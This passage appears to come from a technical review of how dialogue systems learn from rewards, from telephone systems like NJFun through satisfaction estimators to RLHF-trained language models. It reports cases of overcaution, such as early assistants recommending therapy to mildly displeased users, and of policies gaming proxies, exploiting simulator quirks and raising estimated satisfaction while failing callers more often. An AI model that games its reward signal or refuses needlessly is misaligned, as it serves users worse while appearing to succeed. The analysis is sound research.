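The two other measures computed from the logs improved too, but none of the callers' ratings changed significantly. Callers may still have cared about success. Even if completing the task raised a rating by a full point, 12 more completed calls in every 100 would raise the average by only 0.12, which would be hard to detect with 21 people. Some callers may also not have known that the search was slightly wrong. If NJFun missed the town and searched all of New Jersey, the call counted as a failure even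 though the right winery could still be in the list.

Singh and colleagues noticed that callers gave fewer very good and very bad ratings to the learned policy than to the training system, and they had no firm explanation. One possibility is that each training call used a different random policy, whereas every test call used the same one. Some of the random policies must have been very good and others very bad.

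The gain in completed calls came entirely from the later tasks. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on tasks 3 to 6 and fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though the fall was not significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited people who had learned to use the system, since four of every six tasks came after the first two. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the tasks themselves may explain the pattern. If the suggestion is right, the result shows that a policy that maximizes the average return can serve newcomers worse when most of the training calls come from experienced users.

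Random exploration is also a weak baseline here. Singh and colleagues compared the learned policy with five standard hand-designed ones. To avoid recruiting more callers, they averaged the rewards of the training calls that happened to match each policy. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over 12 matching calls. The best standard policy, which always asked open questions and always confirmed the answers, averaged 0.27 over 11, and the other four averaged below zero.

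But the algorithm had chosen the learned policy because it did well on these same calls, so its score of 0.67 is too high. With new callers, the policy scored 0.27, the same as the best hand-designed policy had scored in training. Eleven calls are too few to show that the two were equally good. The experiment gives good evidence that learning beat random choice, but hardly any that it beat the simple rule of asking open questions and confirming everything.

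### Simulated callers

NJFun could learn from 311 calls because its designers had reduced the state to seven features and left only two choices in each state. By contrast, Young and colleagues report that some standard learning algorithms take about 100,000 dialogues to optimize a policy for a realistic system. NJFun's training callers made about six calls each, and at that rate 100,000 dialogues would take more than 17,000 people. The early callers would have to talk to a system that had learned very little.

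Recorded calls are a limited substitute for live callers. If the old system always confirmed the departure city, its logs contain no evidence of what happens when a system doesn't. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, say that a system could in theory learn from people or recorded dialogues, but that the vast number of possible dialogues makes this difficult in practice. Researchers therefore wrote user simulators, programs that play the caller.

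Walker reports that Levin and colleagues used a user simulator in the 1990s to train a travel-planning system, which learned not to search the database until it had collected many of the caller's requirements. Simulators usually exchange meanings with the system rather than speech. The simulator draws the caller's next move at random from a probability distribution that depends on what both sides have said so far. A second program, the error model, then alters that move to imitate speech recognition errors. For example, a simulated caller asked for a departure city might give the city in 70% of cases, the city and a time in 20%, and nothing in 10%. The error model would then sometimes change Torino to Trento.

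The earliest simulators chose each move based only on the last few, so a simulated caller might ask for Torino early in the call and Roma later. Later designers gave each simulated caller a fixed goal and randomized only the choices a real caller would be free to make. Young and colleagues say these simulators can work well but require a lot of hand-crafting. Simulators that learn more of their behaviour from data run short of examples because even a large collection of calls covers few of the situations that can arise.

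Simulation allowed larger experiments than a laboratory could run. Young and colleagues reproduce a test of three dialogue managers for tourist information, with 5,000 simulated dialogues at each level of recognition error. The reward was 20 for a successful dialogue, minus the dialogue's length. When the recognizer made few errors, all three managers did equally well. As errors increased, the two that tracked a belief state did better than the conventional one. Of these two, the one with a learned policy did better than the one with a hand-written policy.

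### Learning the simulator's habits

Such results depend on how closely the simulated callers resemble real ones. A learning algorithm favours any behaviour that earns reward, even if it works only on the simulator. Suppose a simulated caller always states the whole request when the system says "Please give me more information". The algorithm will soon learn to greet callers this way, but real callers will ask what kind of information. Young and colleagues warn that optimization is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour" in a simulator, and that a policy can easily score very well on the simulator that trained it and then perform poorly in field trials.

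Testing a policy on a different simulator from the one it was trained on can reveal whether it relies on quirks of the first. But if neither simulator includes callers who hang up in annoyance, a policy that asks the same question ten times could still do well on both.

A policy can also learn from people, using algorithms that need fewer calls. Young and colleagues describe one, GP-SARSA, which assumes that similar situations have similar values, so each call also provides evidence about situations that didn't occur in it. It also estimates how uncertain each value is and explores where the uncertainty is greatest, instead of at random. Researchers have used it to train a policy in direct conversation with people.

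Outside the laboratory, in a public trial on the Let's Go bus line, systems that tracked a belief state completed more calls than the conventional system at similar rates of recognition error. The trial supports combining learned policies with better tracking of what callers had said, but it can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

A more basic limit of simulators is that a simulated caller has no opinion of the call to use as a reward. The program can only measure how long the call took and, because it has the caller's goal, determine exactly whether the call succeeded. Young and colleagues observe that most learned systems maximize success and minimize length, and justify this by saying that these are typically the most important predictors in PARADISE equations. In the ELVIS equation, however, recognition was the most important predictor and length did not appear. Real callers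 have opinions, but in ordinary use the system has no record of their goals. Researchers can get both by paying people to pursue set goals, although Young and colleagues cite evidence that people recruited online don't rate these conversations accurately.

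## Estimated satisfaction as the reward

A system can reward its policy for successful calls only if it knows which calls succeeded, and outside the laboratory only the caller knows what she wanted. Even when researchers set the task, whether a call counts as a success can depend on who judges it. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a paid user who has to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system names a restaurant and gives the number, and the user says goodbye without asking for the address. The call failed the assigned task, but the user rates it a success.

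Callers' own ratings can also be unreliable or missing. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) reports that paid users forget parts of the task or worry that their answers will affect their pay. Real users often hang up as soon as they have what they need, and those who do answer may be too polite to complain. Laboratory researchers usually dealt with this by training only on calls in which the user's judgment matched the check against the assigned task. This wastes the other calls and still requires a known task.

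Task success also leaves out how the user felt about the call. In 2017, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues proposed using estimated satisfaction as the reward instead, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*. They argued that success represents the system's view of a call, while satisfaction represents the view of the user, who decides whether to call again. Researchers had originally used success because it correlated with satisfaction. Satisfaction can also be estimated from the course of the conversation without knowing the caller's goal, so one estimator might work for many services.

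### Two rewards for the same call

The estimator predicts Interaction Quality (IQ), the score from 1 to 5 that experts give the call so far. Ultes and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the 200 bus calls of the LEGO corpus. Its 16 features come from the system's logs and are not specific to buses. They include rejections, the recognizer's confidence and repeated questions.

The usual reward, based on task success, is

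*R*(success) = −*T* + 20 × *success*,

where *T* is the number of exchanges and *success* is 1 or 0. The reward based on satisfaction is

*R*(IQ) = −*T* + 5 × (*iq* − 1),

where *iq* is the estimated score at the last exchange. Multiplying by 5 gives both rewards the same bonus range, from 0 to 20.

In an invented example, a caller gets the right train from Torino to Milano after nine exchanges, but the system asked for the departure city three times and the final satisfaction estimate is 2. The success reward is −9 + 20 = 11, and the satisfaction reward is −9 + 5 = −4. A policy trained on satisfaction would learn to avoid calls like this one, which training on success would reinforce.

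Two successful real calls to a restaurant service show the same contrast. In the first, a policy trained on success repeated its greeting and then asked about the price range three times, though the caller had asked for an expensive restaurant at the start. The call took seven exchanges and had an estimated score of 1. In the second, a policy trained on IQ confirmed the type of food twice but otherwise moved on, and finished in six exchanges with a score of 4. The formulas give success rewards of 13 and 14, and satisfaction rewards of −7 and 9.

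The estimator got within one point of the experts' score in 89% of cases, and Ultes and colleagues say that an error of one point matters little for the reward. But one point changes the reward as much as five exchanges do, and the calls in their simulations lasted only four to nine exchanges on average. Random errors of this size would average out over many calls, but if the errors always favoured the same behaviour, the policy would learn that behaviour.

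### From bus times to restaurants and laptops

Ultes, Miehle and Minker had earlier tried the idea on the bus service itself in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*. They reasoned that a policy trained on satisfaction should succeed about as often as one trained on task success, since users are unlikely to be satisfied with a failed call, and should achieve higher satisfaction. Their satisfaction reward included a bonus of 20 if the final estimated IQ was at least 4. They trained five policies for each reward on 1,000 simulated calls.

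Over the last 200 training calls, the policies trained on IQ succeeded in 56.3% of calls and had an average estimated IQ of 2.0, compared with 45.4% and 1.5 for those trained on success. The confidence intervals were about ±10 percentage points for success and ±0.5 for IQ, so both differences could be due to chance. An average of 2.0 also suggests that few calls earned the bonus, which leaves a policy little to learn from. The graded reward in the later study avoids this problem because it also distinguishes an IQ of 1 from an IQ of 3.

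In that later study, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues used the bus estimator to train policies in simulation for six other services, which helped users find restaurants in Cambridge, hotels in Cambridge, restaurants in San Francisco, hotels in San Francisco, laptops, and TVs. A user simulator played the caller, and an error model corrupted 0%, 15% or 30% of the caller's meanings. For each service and error rate, the researchers trained policies on 1,000 simulated calls, tested them on 100 more, and repeated this three times. The following table averages their results over the six services.

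| Error rate | Success rate, success reward | Success rate, IQ reward | Estimated IQ, success reward | Estimated IQ, IQ reward | Exchanges, success reward | Exchanges, IQ reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 93% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 15% | 73% | 71% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 60% | 55% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 |

Estimated IQ was higher with the IQ reward in all 18 combinations of service and error rate, significantly in 16. Average success rates were similar without errors, but with errors the IQ reward led to much lower success in some services. Success was 66% with the IQ reward and 79% with the success reward for Cambridge hotels at 15% errors, and 76% and 84% for Cambridge restaurants at 30%. Four of the 18 differences in success were significant, and all four favoured the success reward.

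Ultes and colleagues suggest that the estimator does worse on services that differ more from the bus line. They also point out that noise makes successful and failed calls look more alike, because even a successful call then contains many misunderstandings. Its estimated IQ may be hardly better than that of a failed call, in which case the reward does little to steer the policy toward success.

### A test with people

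Ultes and colleagues also trained policies for the Cambridge restaurant service on calls from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. After each call, users said whether they had found all the information they wanted and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The researchers could then compare success, estimated IQ, and the user's own satisfaction rating, converted by the same formula as IQ, as rewards.

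All three rewards led to similar success rates. Users gave slightly higher satisfaction ratings to policies trained on estimated IQ than to those trained on success, and slightly higher ratings again to policies trained on users' own ratings. The satisfaction ratings are the most direct evidence that a policy trained on the bus estimator can please people, since users gave them without regard to the estimator.

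The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers trained only two policies for each reward and reported the ratings as learning curves without a significance test. Cambridge restaurants was also the easiest service, with three search criteria and 110 restaurants. Both rewards had produced a 98% success rate there in simulation without errors. The test therefore can't show how callers would react to the harder services, where the IQ reward lowered the success rate most.

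A system can learn directly from users' own ratings if callers are willing to give one after every call. The estimator is useful mainly because most callers are unwilling to do this.

### A better estimator

Ultes developed a recurrent network that reads the exchanges in order. On unseen calls, it matched the experts' scores better than the support vector machine did. To find out whether a better estimator produces better policies, he trained policies in simulation for five of the services, using task success, the older estimator or the new one as the reward.

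The choice of reward made little difference to success. At 30% errors, the average success rate over the five services was 83% with the success reward, 81% with the older estimator and 82% with the recurrent network. Calls were shorter with the recurrent network, at 7.7 exchanges compared with 8.2 for each of the others, but most of the differences for individual services were not significant.

Ultes had worried that the network might learn patterns peculiar to the bus calls, and he concluded from these results that it had not. But Ultes and Maier (2021) wrote in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction* that the network's performance "degrades drastically" when users behave very differently from those in the training data, and they went back to the support vector machine for their experiments. The 2019 simulations probably did not vary users' behaviour enough to reveal this weakness.

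Ultes did not test the new policies on people, and thought a different estimator was unlikely to fundamentally change the earlier result. In *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains*, Ultes and Maier (2021) combined simulations across services with learning from real users in one of them. They compared the resulting policy with policies that learned directly from users' ratings of satisfaction and success.

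### Mixing success and satisfaction

If satisfaction alone costs some success, an obvious remedy is to reward both. In their study of blended rewards, Ultes and Maier used

*R* = *w* × 20 × *success* + (1 − *w*) × 5 × (*iq* − 1) − *T*,

where *w* is the weight on success. They also tried a gated version, which gives both bonuses only if the call succeeds. In the gated version, a pleasant failure earns nothing except the penalty for its length.

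They trained five policies of each kind on 3,000 simulated calls to the Cambridge restaurant service. To make the task harder, they used an error rate of 15% and a simulated user who volunteered less information.

| Weight on success | Success rate, plain | Success rate, gated | Estimated IQ, plain | Estimated IQ, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (satisfaction only) | 78% | 80% | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 88% | 2.34 | 2.54 |
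| 1 (success only) | 90% | 87% | 1.96 | 2.31 |

With the plain reward, a policy trained only on satisfaction failed in 22% of calls, compared with 10% for one trained only on success. In the 2017 simulations of the same service, the two rewards gave similar success rates (86% and 85%) at a 15% error rate, and the satisfaction reward significantly reduced success only at 30%. Ultes and Maier recommend a weight of 0.6, which recovered most of the lost success and kept part of the gain in IQ.

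The advantage of the gate is less certain. When all the weight is on success, the two formulas are identical, yet the gated policies had an estimated IQ of 2.31 and the plain ones 1.96. This difference of 0.35 must come from chance or from the training method, which learns a single policy for all the weights together. It is larger than the difference of 0.20 at the recommended weight, so the gate may have added little there.

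Ultes and Maier also recorded each policy's next action in 252 constructed states of a call, for example one in which the system is 60% sure of the type of food and doesn't know the area. Policies trained mostly on satisfaction confirmed more often. In many of the same states, policies trained mostly on success asked for new information instead.

They conclude that making sure of what the user said increases satisfaction. This is plausible, and the Communicator data also linked explicit confirmation with satisfaction. But one of the estimator's 16 inputs is whether the system's action is a confirmation. Confirmations in the bus calls may have coincided with high scores because the system was usually making progress when it confirmed something. A policy that confirmed more would then score higher even if it made no more progress. In these simulations, the policies that confirmed most also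 succeeded least.

### Estimators that read the words

The 16 features come from the speech recognizer and the dialogue manager. Some of these features can be unavailable, because a typed chatbot has no recognizer and commercial recognizers often return only their best transcription. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, therefore trained estimators on the words of the 400 annotated bus calls.

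The best model was a hierarchical recurrent network, which combines the words of each turn and then combines the turns. Its unweighted average recall was 0.55, about the same as the 0.54 of Ultes's network, but its rank correlation was slightly higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.81.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did worse. One that could read about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) reached a recall of 0.47, and a smaller one that read each turn separately reached 0.35. Rojas-Barahona attributes this to the length of the calls and the small number of annotated examples. The average call had 1,444 tokens and the longest 6,590, more than the transformers could process in the available memory. These results are weak evidence about current models because they come from models of that period.

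Rojas-Barahona then used the hierarchical network to supply the reward in error-free simulated calls to the bus service. When callers could specify four things, such as origin and time, the satisfaction reward and the success reward both led to 99% success. When callers could also specify the neighbourhoods of both stops, the satisfaction reward led to 97% success in 8.9 exchanges, compared with 81% in 11 exchanges for the success reward.

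Surprisingly, the policy trained on satisfaction succeeded more often than the one trained on success. One possible reason is that the success reward treats a failed call that got five details right the same as one that got none. The estimated satisfaction score may rise with partial progress, so the policy could learn from calls before it was able to complete one. The experiment used three training runs of 1,000 calls each, and the policy trained on success might have caught up with more training.

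A policy trained on the same network's scores succeeded in only 44% of calls about Cambridge restaurants, compared with 99% for one trained on success. The results also varied widely between runs. The network had been trained on the wording of bus calls, which gave it little basis for scoring conversations about food. The 16 features contain no words, so they carry over to other services better.

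### Asking the caller only when unsure

Su and colleagues built a system that learns to predict its own callers' verdicts while it learns the policy, instead of transferring an estimator from another service. They asked callers, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", so the model predicts success as the user perceives it rather than satisfaction.

Calls differ in length, so a recurrent network first turns each call into a list of 64 numbers. The researchers trained the network to compress a call and then reconstruct it, using 8,565 recorded calls to the restaurant service. The training needed no ratings, but it needed many recorded calls to the same service.

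A Gaussian process then predicts whether the caller will say yes. The model assumes that similar calls have similar outcomes, with the similarity of two calls **d** and **d**′ given by

*k*(**d**, **d**′) = *p*² exp(−‖**d** − **d**′‖² / 2*l*²) + σₙ².

The first term shrinks as the calls become less alike, at a rate set by *l*, and *p*² sets its size. The second term allows for noise in the ratings, so that one careless answer doesn't count too heavily. For a new call, the model produces a score with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of success is

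*P*(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The system asks the caller only if this probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85.

Suppose the mean is 1.5. If the system has rated many similar calls and the variance is 0.2, the probability is Φ(1.37), or 91%, and the system records a success without asking. If it has rated few similar calls and the variance is 3, the probability is Φ(0.75), or 77%, and it asks. At the start of training it asks after almost every call, and the range of probabilities in which it asks narrows to its final width over the first 50 calls. The reward is again 20 for a success, minus the number of exchanges.

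Su and colleagues trained three policies for each of four systems, this one and three others, and compared the systems in calls from Mechanical Turk users. Of the other three, one learned from every user's verdict, another learned only from calls in which the verdict matched the task's outcome, and the third used a success predictor trained on simulated calls.

| Source of the reward | Users reporting success, calls 400–500 | Users reporting success, calls 500–850 |
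|---|---|---|
| Verdict matching the task | 85.0% | not tested |
| Predictor trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | not tested |
| Every user's verdict | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Active learning | 91.7% | 90.9% |

Over the first 500 calls, active learning did about as well as using every verdict. After that it did significantly better, which Su and colleagues attribute to its allowance for careless answers. The system that required a match with the task needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones.

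Active learning made most ratings unnecessary. The three policies took part in 2,550 calls, and the system requested a rating after 454 of them (18%), or about 150 per policy.

For those 2,096 calls, its predictions matched the users' verdicts about 95% of the time. A program that always predicted success would have been right 90% of the time, because users reported success in 1,892 of the calls. When the model predicted failure it was always right, but it detected only 52% of the 204 failures. The policy therefore received the full bonus for about 98 calls that users had rated as failures.

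These errors matter more as the policy improves. A good policy produces few failures, so the model has few examples of failure to learn from, and its uncertainty about a typical call is too low for the system to ask the user for feedback. If a change in the policy caused a new kind of failure that closely resembled earlier successes, the system might keep rewarding it. An evaluator could guard against this by also asking for feedback after a small random sample of calls.

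### Higher scores without better calls

In the simulated experiments, the same estimator supplied both the reward and the measure of satisfaction. A rise in estimated IQ therefore shows that the policy learned to get high scores, as it was trained to do, but not that callers would be more satisfied. Ultes and colleagues call the rise natural.

Ultes had two estimators but scored each IQ policy only with the one that had trained it. Scoring each policy with the other estimator would have been a better test. At a 30% error rate, the older estimator gave calls from the policy trained on success an average of 2.49, while the recurrent network gave them 2.78. This difference of 0.29 is larger than the 0.19 gain that the recurrent network measured for the policy it had trained. Using the other estimator would still miss any errors that the two share, and they may share some because both learned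 from the same 200 bus calls.

Simulated callers have no opinion of a call, so they can't be used to check estimated satisfaction. For a simulated call, the estimate only predicts how experts would rate the call if a person had behaved as the simulator did. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, propose simulating users' satisfaction as well as their replies. Such a simulator would give evaluators a second estimate, but that estimate would also come from a model and would need checking against people's ratings.

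Success rates and call lengths are more trustworthy, because the simulator knows the goal and the estimator isn't used to measure them. By these measures, a satisfaction reward usually produces a competent policy, but it can also raise the estimate while serving the caller worse. In the blended study, the policies with the highest estimated IQ under the plain reward also failed most often.

This can happen because of the features the estimator uses. Suppose a caller asks for an Italian restaurant, and the recognizer returns "Indian" with high confidence. The system names an Indian restaurant, and the caller says thank you before she has taken in the name. The call had no rejections, no repeated questions and few exchanges, so every feature looks good, and none could reveal the mistake. Ultes, Miehle and Minker cite an earlier result in which a decision based on IQ identified successful calls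 with a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the calls it classed as successful had failed.

The test with people is evidence against the worst version of this worry, since success did not fall and users were slightly more satisfied. But it covered one easy service. Callers would be most likely to notice the difference under the combination that caused trouble in simulation, frequent errors and uncooperative users.

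Active learning avoids the circularity, because Su and colleagues judged their policies by the users' own verdicts, including those the system had not asked for during learning. However, they used only perceived success, and they acknowledge that this reward may be too simple for many commercial services. The method does not require the system to ask about success. A system could instead ask how satisfied the caller was, predict the answer from similar calls, and ask again only when the prediction was uncertain. Ultes and colleagues planned to use active learning to reduce the number of expert ratings their estimator needs.

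## What preference training of language models kept and dropped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains a system on a learned estimate of people's judgements, but the estimate scores one reply instead of a whole conversation. Two papers describe the method in detail. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a conversational assistant at Anthropic. These papers show how the practice began, but developers publish only part of what they do, so current models may be trained differently.

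### From comparisons to a reward

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next words of web pages, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies that models had written to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
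3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the imitating model until it wrote replies that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model takes the preceding text *x* and a reply *y* and returns a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* after the same text is then

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *b*) − *r*(*x*, *a*))).

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and a reply that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −log *P*(winner over loser) over all the pairs in the rankings. A ranking of four replies contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

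The policy π then maximizes

*J*(reply) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))],

where E is the average over stored prompts *x* and the replies *y* that the policy writes to them. The model from the imitation step is π₀. The term with β penalizes the policy for replies that π₀ would have been much less likely to write, which discourages odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, because the model otherwise did worse on standard language tests.

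They describe the set-up as a bandit environment, a decision problem with a single step. The model is given a prompt, writes a reply and receives a reward, and then the episode ends.

Bai and colleagues applied preference training to conversations. Crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with any text-based task, saw two replies at each turn, chose the better one and continued the conversation from it. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In the reinforcement learning step, the researchers trained the policy to write only the next reply in conversations that ended with a user's message.

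### The turns that training never samples

A dialogue policy trained on the return maximizes a different quantity:

*J*(dialogue) = E[*R*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + *R*(*x*₂, *y*₂) + … + *R*(*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)].

Here *x*₂ consists of *x*₁, the system's reply *y*₁ and the user's next turn, and each later *x* is built the same way until the conversation ends. To estimate this average, a researcher needs people or a simulator to supply the user's later turns.

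Estimating *J*(reply) requires no new user turns. The text *x* may contain many user turns, but people wrote those in answer to other replies, before this policy wrote anything. Preference training therefore takes account of the conversation so far but never samples the turns that would follow the reply.

Suppose someone types "When does the last train to Milano leave?" without saying where she is. The model can assume she is in Torino and answer "At 8 p.m.", or it can ask which city she is leaving from. A rater who sees only the request and the two replies compares a complete answer with a question that gives no train time. If the reward model scores the answer one point higher, it predicts that 73% of raters would choose the answer, and the policy learns to answer without asking.

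Now use the dialogue researchers' usual reward, 20 for a success minus 1 for each exchange. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask are in Torino, and that half of the others notice the wrong assumption and correct it in a second exchange. The rest miss their train. Asking takes two exchanges and succeeds 95% of the time. The expected returns are

Answering: 0.6 × 19 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.2 × (−1) = 14.8

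Asking: 0.95 × 20 − 2 = 17.

The question is the better choice, although it is a poor answer by itself. It would be the worse choice if more than about 81% of the people were in Torino, since most of them would then go through an unnecessary extra exchange.

The two objectives could still agree if raters scored each reply by how well they expected the conversation to end. Then *r*(*x*, *y*) would estimate the value *Q* that dialogue researchers computed from later rewards, and one-step training would favour the question. This depends on whether raters can predict, from an unfinished conversation, what the user will say and how the model will use it.

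Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that raters favour complete but presumptuous answers, which would explain why language models of the time rarely asked what a user meant. For example, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini both picked one meaning of "football" and answered.

To test a remedy, they trained three small language models on questions people had typed into Google. For each question, a model wrote six clarifying questions. In one version, an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies, ranked the six. In another, simulated users answered each clarifying question and the model then gave its final answer. The ranking depended on how many users got the answer they expected, with one simulated user for each answer that human annotators had accepted.

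| Training | Model replies per conversation | F1, Llama 2 | F1, Llama 3 | F1, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, examples only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ranked by reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, ranked by outcome | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by outcome | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

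Ranking by outcome beat ranking by the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points on F1, which measures how closely the model's answers match the ones users expected, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Part of the gain may come from the simulated users, because the program that played them had the expected answer in its prompt. It could give hints that a real user who didn't know the answer could not. The researchers discarded simulated replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still narrow the possibilities. F1 for Llama 2 also rose from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but it could equally mean that ranking by outcome favoured questions that drew hints from the simulator.

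When the model could choose whether to ask a clarifying question, training favored the direct answer in a tie, which acts as a small penalty on extra turns. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random in the same proportions. It did better at answering directly when a question was unambiguous and its answer was correct (61.9% against 55.4%). The model learned something from outcomes about when it could safely answer, but little about which questions people find ambiguous.

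### Who judges the conversation

In the telephone studies, the person who rated a call was usually the person who had made it. InstructGPT's raters read prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. Ouyang and colleagues asked the raters to infer what the customer wanted, and acknowledged that the raters might be wrong. They also told raters to skip very unclear requests. Clarifying questions are most useful for those requests, so the data probably contained few cases where raters would have preferred one.

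Anthropic's developers kept the user's own judgement when they trained their assistant. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote the requests, carried on the conversation and chose between replies to their own messages. They were more like the paid volunteers in laboratory trials of telephone systems than callers who needed a train. They rarely checked facts, and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

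### When the verdict comes

Both groups collected judgements after individual replies rather than ratings of finished conversations. How much this loses depends on the request. If a customer asks for a short story about a bear that goes to the beach, the story is nearly the whole interaction, so judging the story loses little. Only 8.4% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data were chat, so judging replies suited most of that data.

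In longer conversations, raters saw the earlier turns, so they could favour the reply that better repaired an earlier mistake. Bai and colleagues also gave their reward model the whole conversation but trained it to score only the last reply.

But a comparison can't show that the conversation is going badly. Both replies follow the same text, so anything the earlier turns contributed to both scores cancels out. Adding ten points to the score of every possible reply to one text would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. The experts who rated bus calls could give a clear prompt the lowest mark because of what came before it, whereas a comparison at that point could show only whether the prompt was better or worse than some alternative.

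This limitation does no harm when the policy writes a single reply to a text it can't influence. It matters when a developer wants to add up the scores of several replies in a conversation, because the comparisons don't establish whether a score of 2 early on is worth the same as a 2 later. To calculate a return, the developer would need raters to compare or score whole conversations, or some other measure of how they ended.

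### Costs, repairs and credit

PARADISE subtracted costs such as repairs and elapsed time. The InstructGPT objective instead subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is unrelated to the user's effort. Bai and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with a weight so small (0.001) that they thought it might be unnecessary. Raters may have penalized rambling or repetition by choosing the other reply, so their judgements probably still reflected some of the user's effort. But no term counted exchanges, so a policy was not directly penalized for taking three exchanges to do something it could have done in one.

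Preference training kept credit assignment within a reply but dropped it between replies. The reward arrives at the end of a reply, and the learning algorithm has to work out which words contributed to it, much as NJFun's algorithm had to work out which prompts led to a correct search. If a model wrongly assumes Torino in its first reply and the user discovers the mistake in the fourth exchange, the preference recorded there compares two candidate fourth replies, so it doesn't train the model to change the first.

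The reply chosen at one turn still affected what the model could learn from later turns. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke the assistant and choose the more harmful of two replies, which then continued the conversation. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Early policies were too cautious, and many recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They advised others to continue conversations from the better reply.

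### Checking the score

Developers checked their reward models against human judgement. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The small drop is reassuring. This comparison tests the same thing as fitting a PARADISE equation on some callers and trying it on others.

Bai and colleagues also ran a cross-check that was missing from Ultes's work on estimated satisfaction. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to score it independently. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the independent one did. Bai and colleagues note that both models could still share errors.

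Bai and colleagues came closest to judging whole conversations in their test with people. Crowdworkers talked to two versions of the assistant at once and chose between their replies at every turn. The reward model had predicted much larger improvements than these choices showed. One reason was that it had scored single replies added to conversations written by other models, whereas in the test the two competing versions wrote all the assistant's turns. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the conversations from the test, a significant part of the gap disappeared.

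Both groups also tested their models on criteria other than preference, such as truthfulness, toxic language and standard skills. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Neither paper measured whether people got what they wanted from a conversation.

### Reasons for judging single replies

The telephone researchers could check success because they had set the task. In InstructGPT's data, about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and a request for a story about a bear, for example, has no single correct answer. Only about 18% were question answering or classification, which are easier to check.

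Comparisons also produce more data than ratings of whole conversations. A rater who ranked nine replies supplied 36 pairs, and Bai and colleagues got about four judgements from a conversation that would have yielded one overall score. Comparing replies also removes differences in how generously people rate, because the same person judges both replies at the same time. Raters can still disagree about which reply is better. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these are kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26.

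Training on whole conversations also required a way to produce the user's turns. Bai and colleagues planned to train policies over several turns, but said they would first need a separate model to write the human side. They already used a language model to write 369,000 additional prompts, alongside 137,000 from their own data. Unlike those prompts, a simulated user's messages have to respond to what the policy says.

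Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. One reward model covered stories, summaries and questions, whereas the satisfaction estimator from the bus line did worse on services unlike the bus line. A language model also chooses every word, whereas NJFun had learned to choose between prompts written by its designers.

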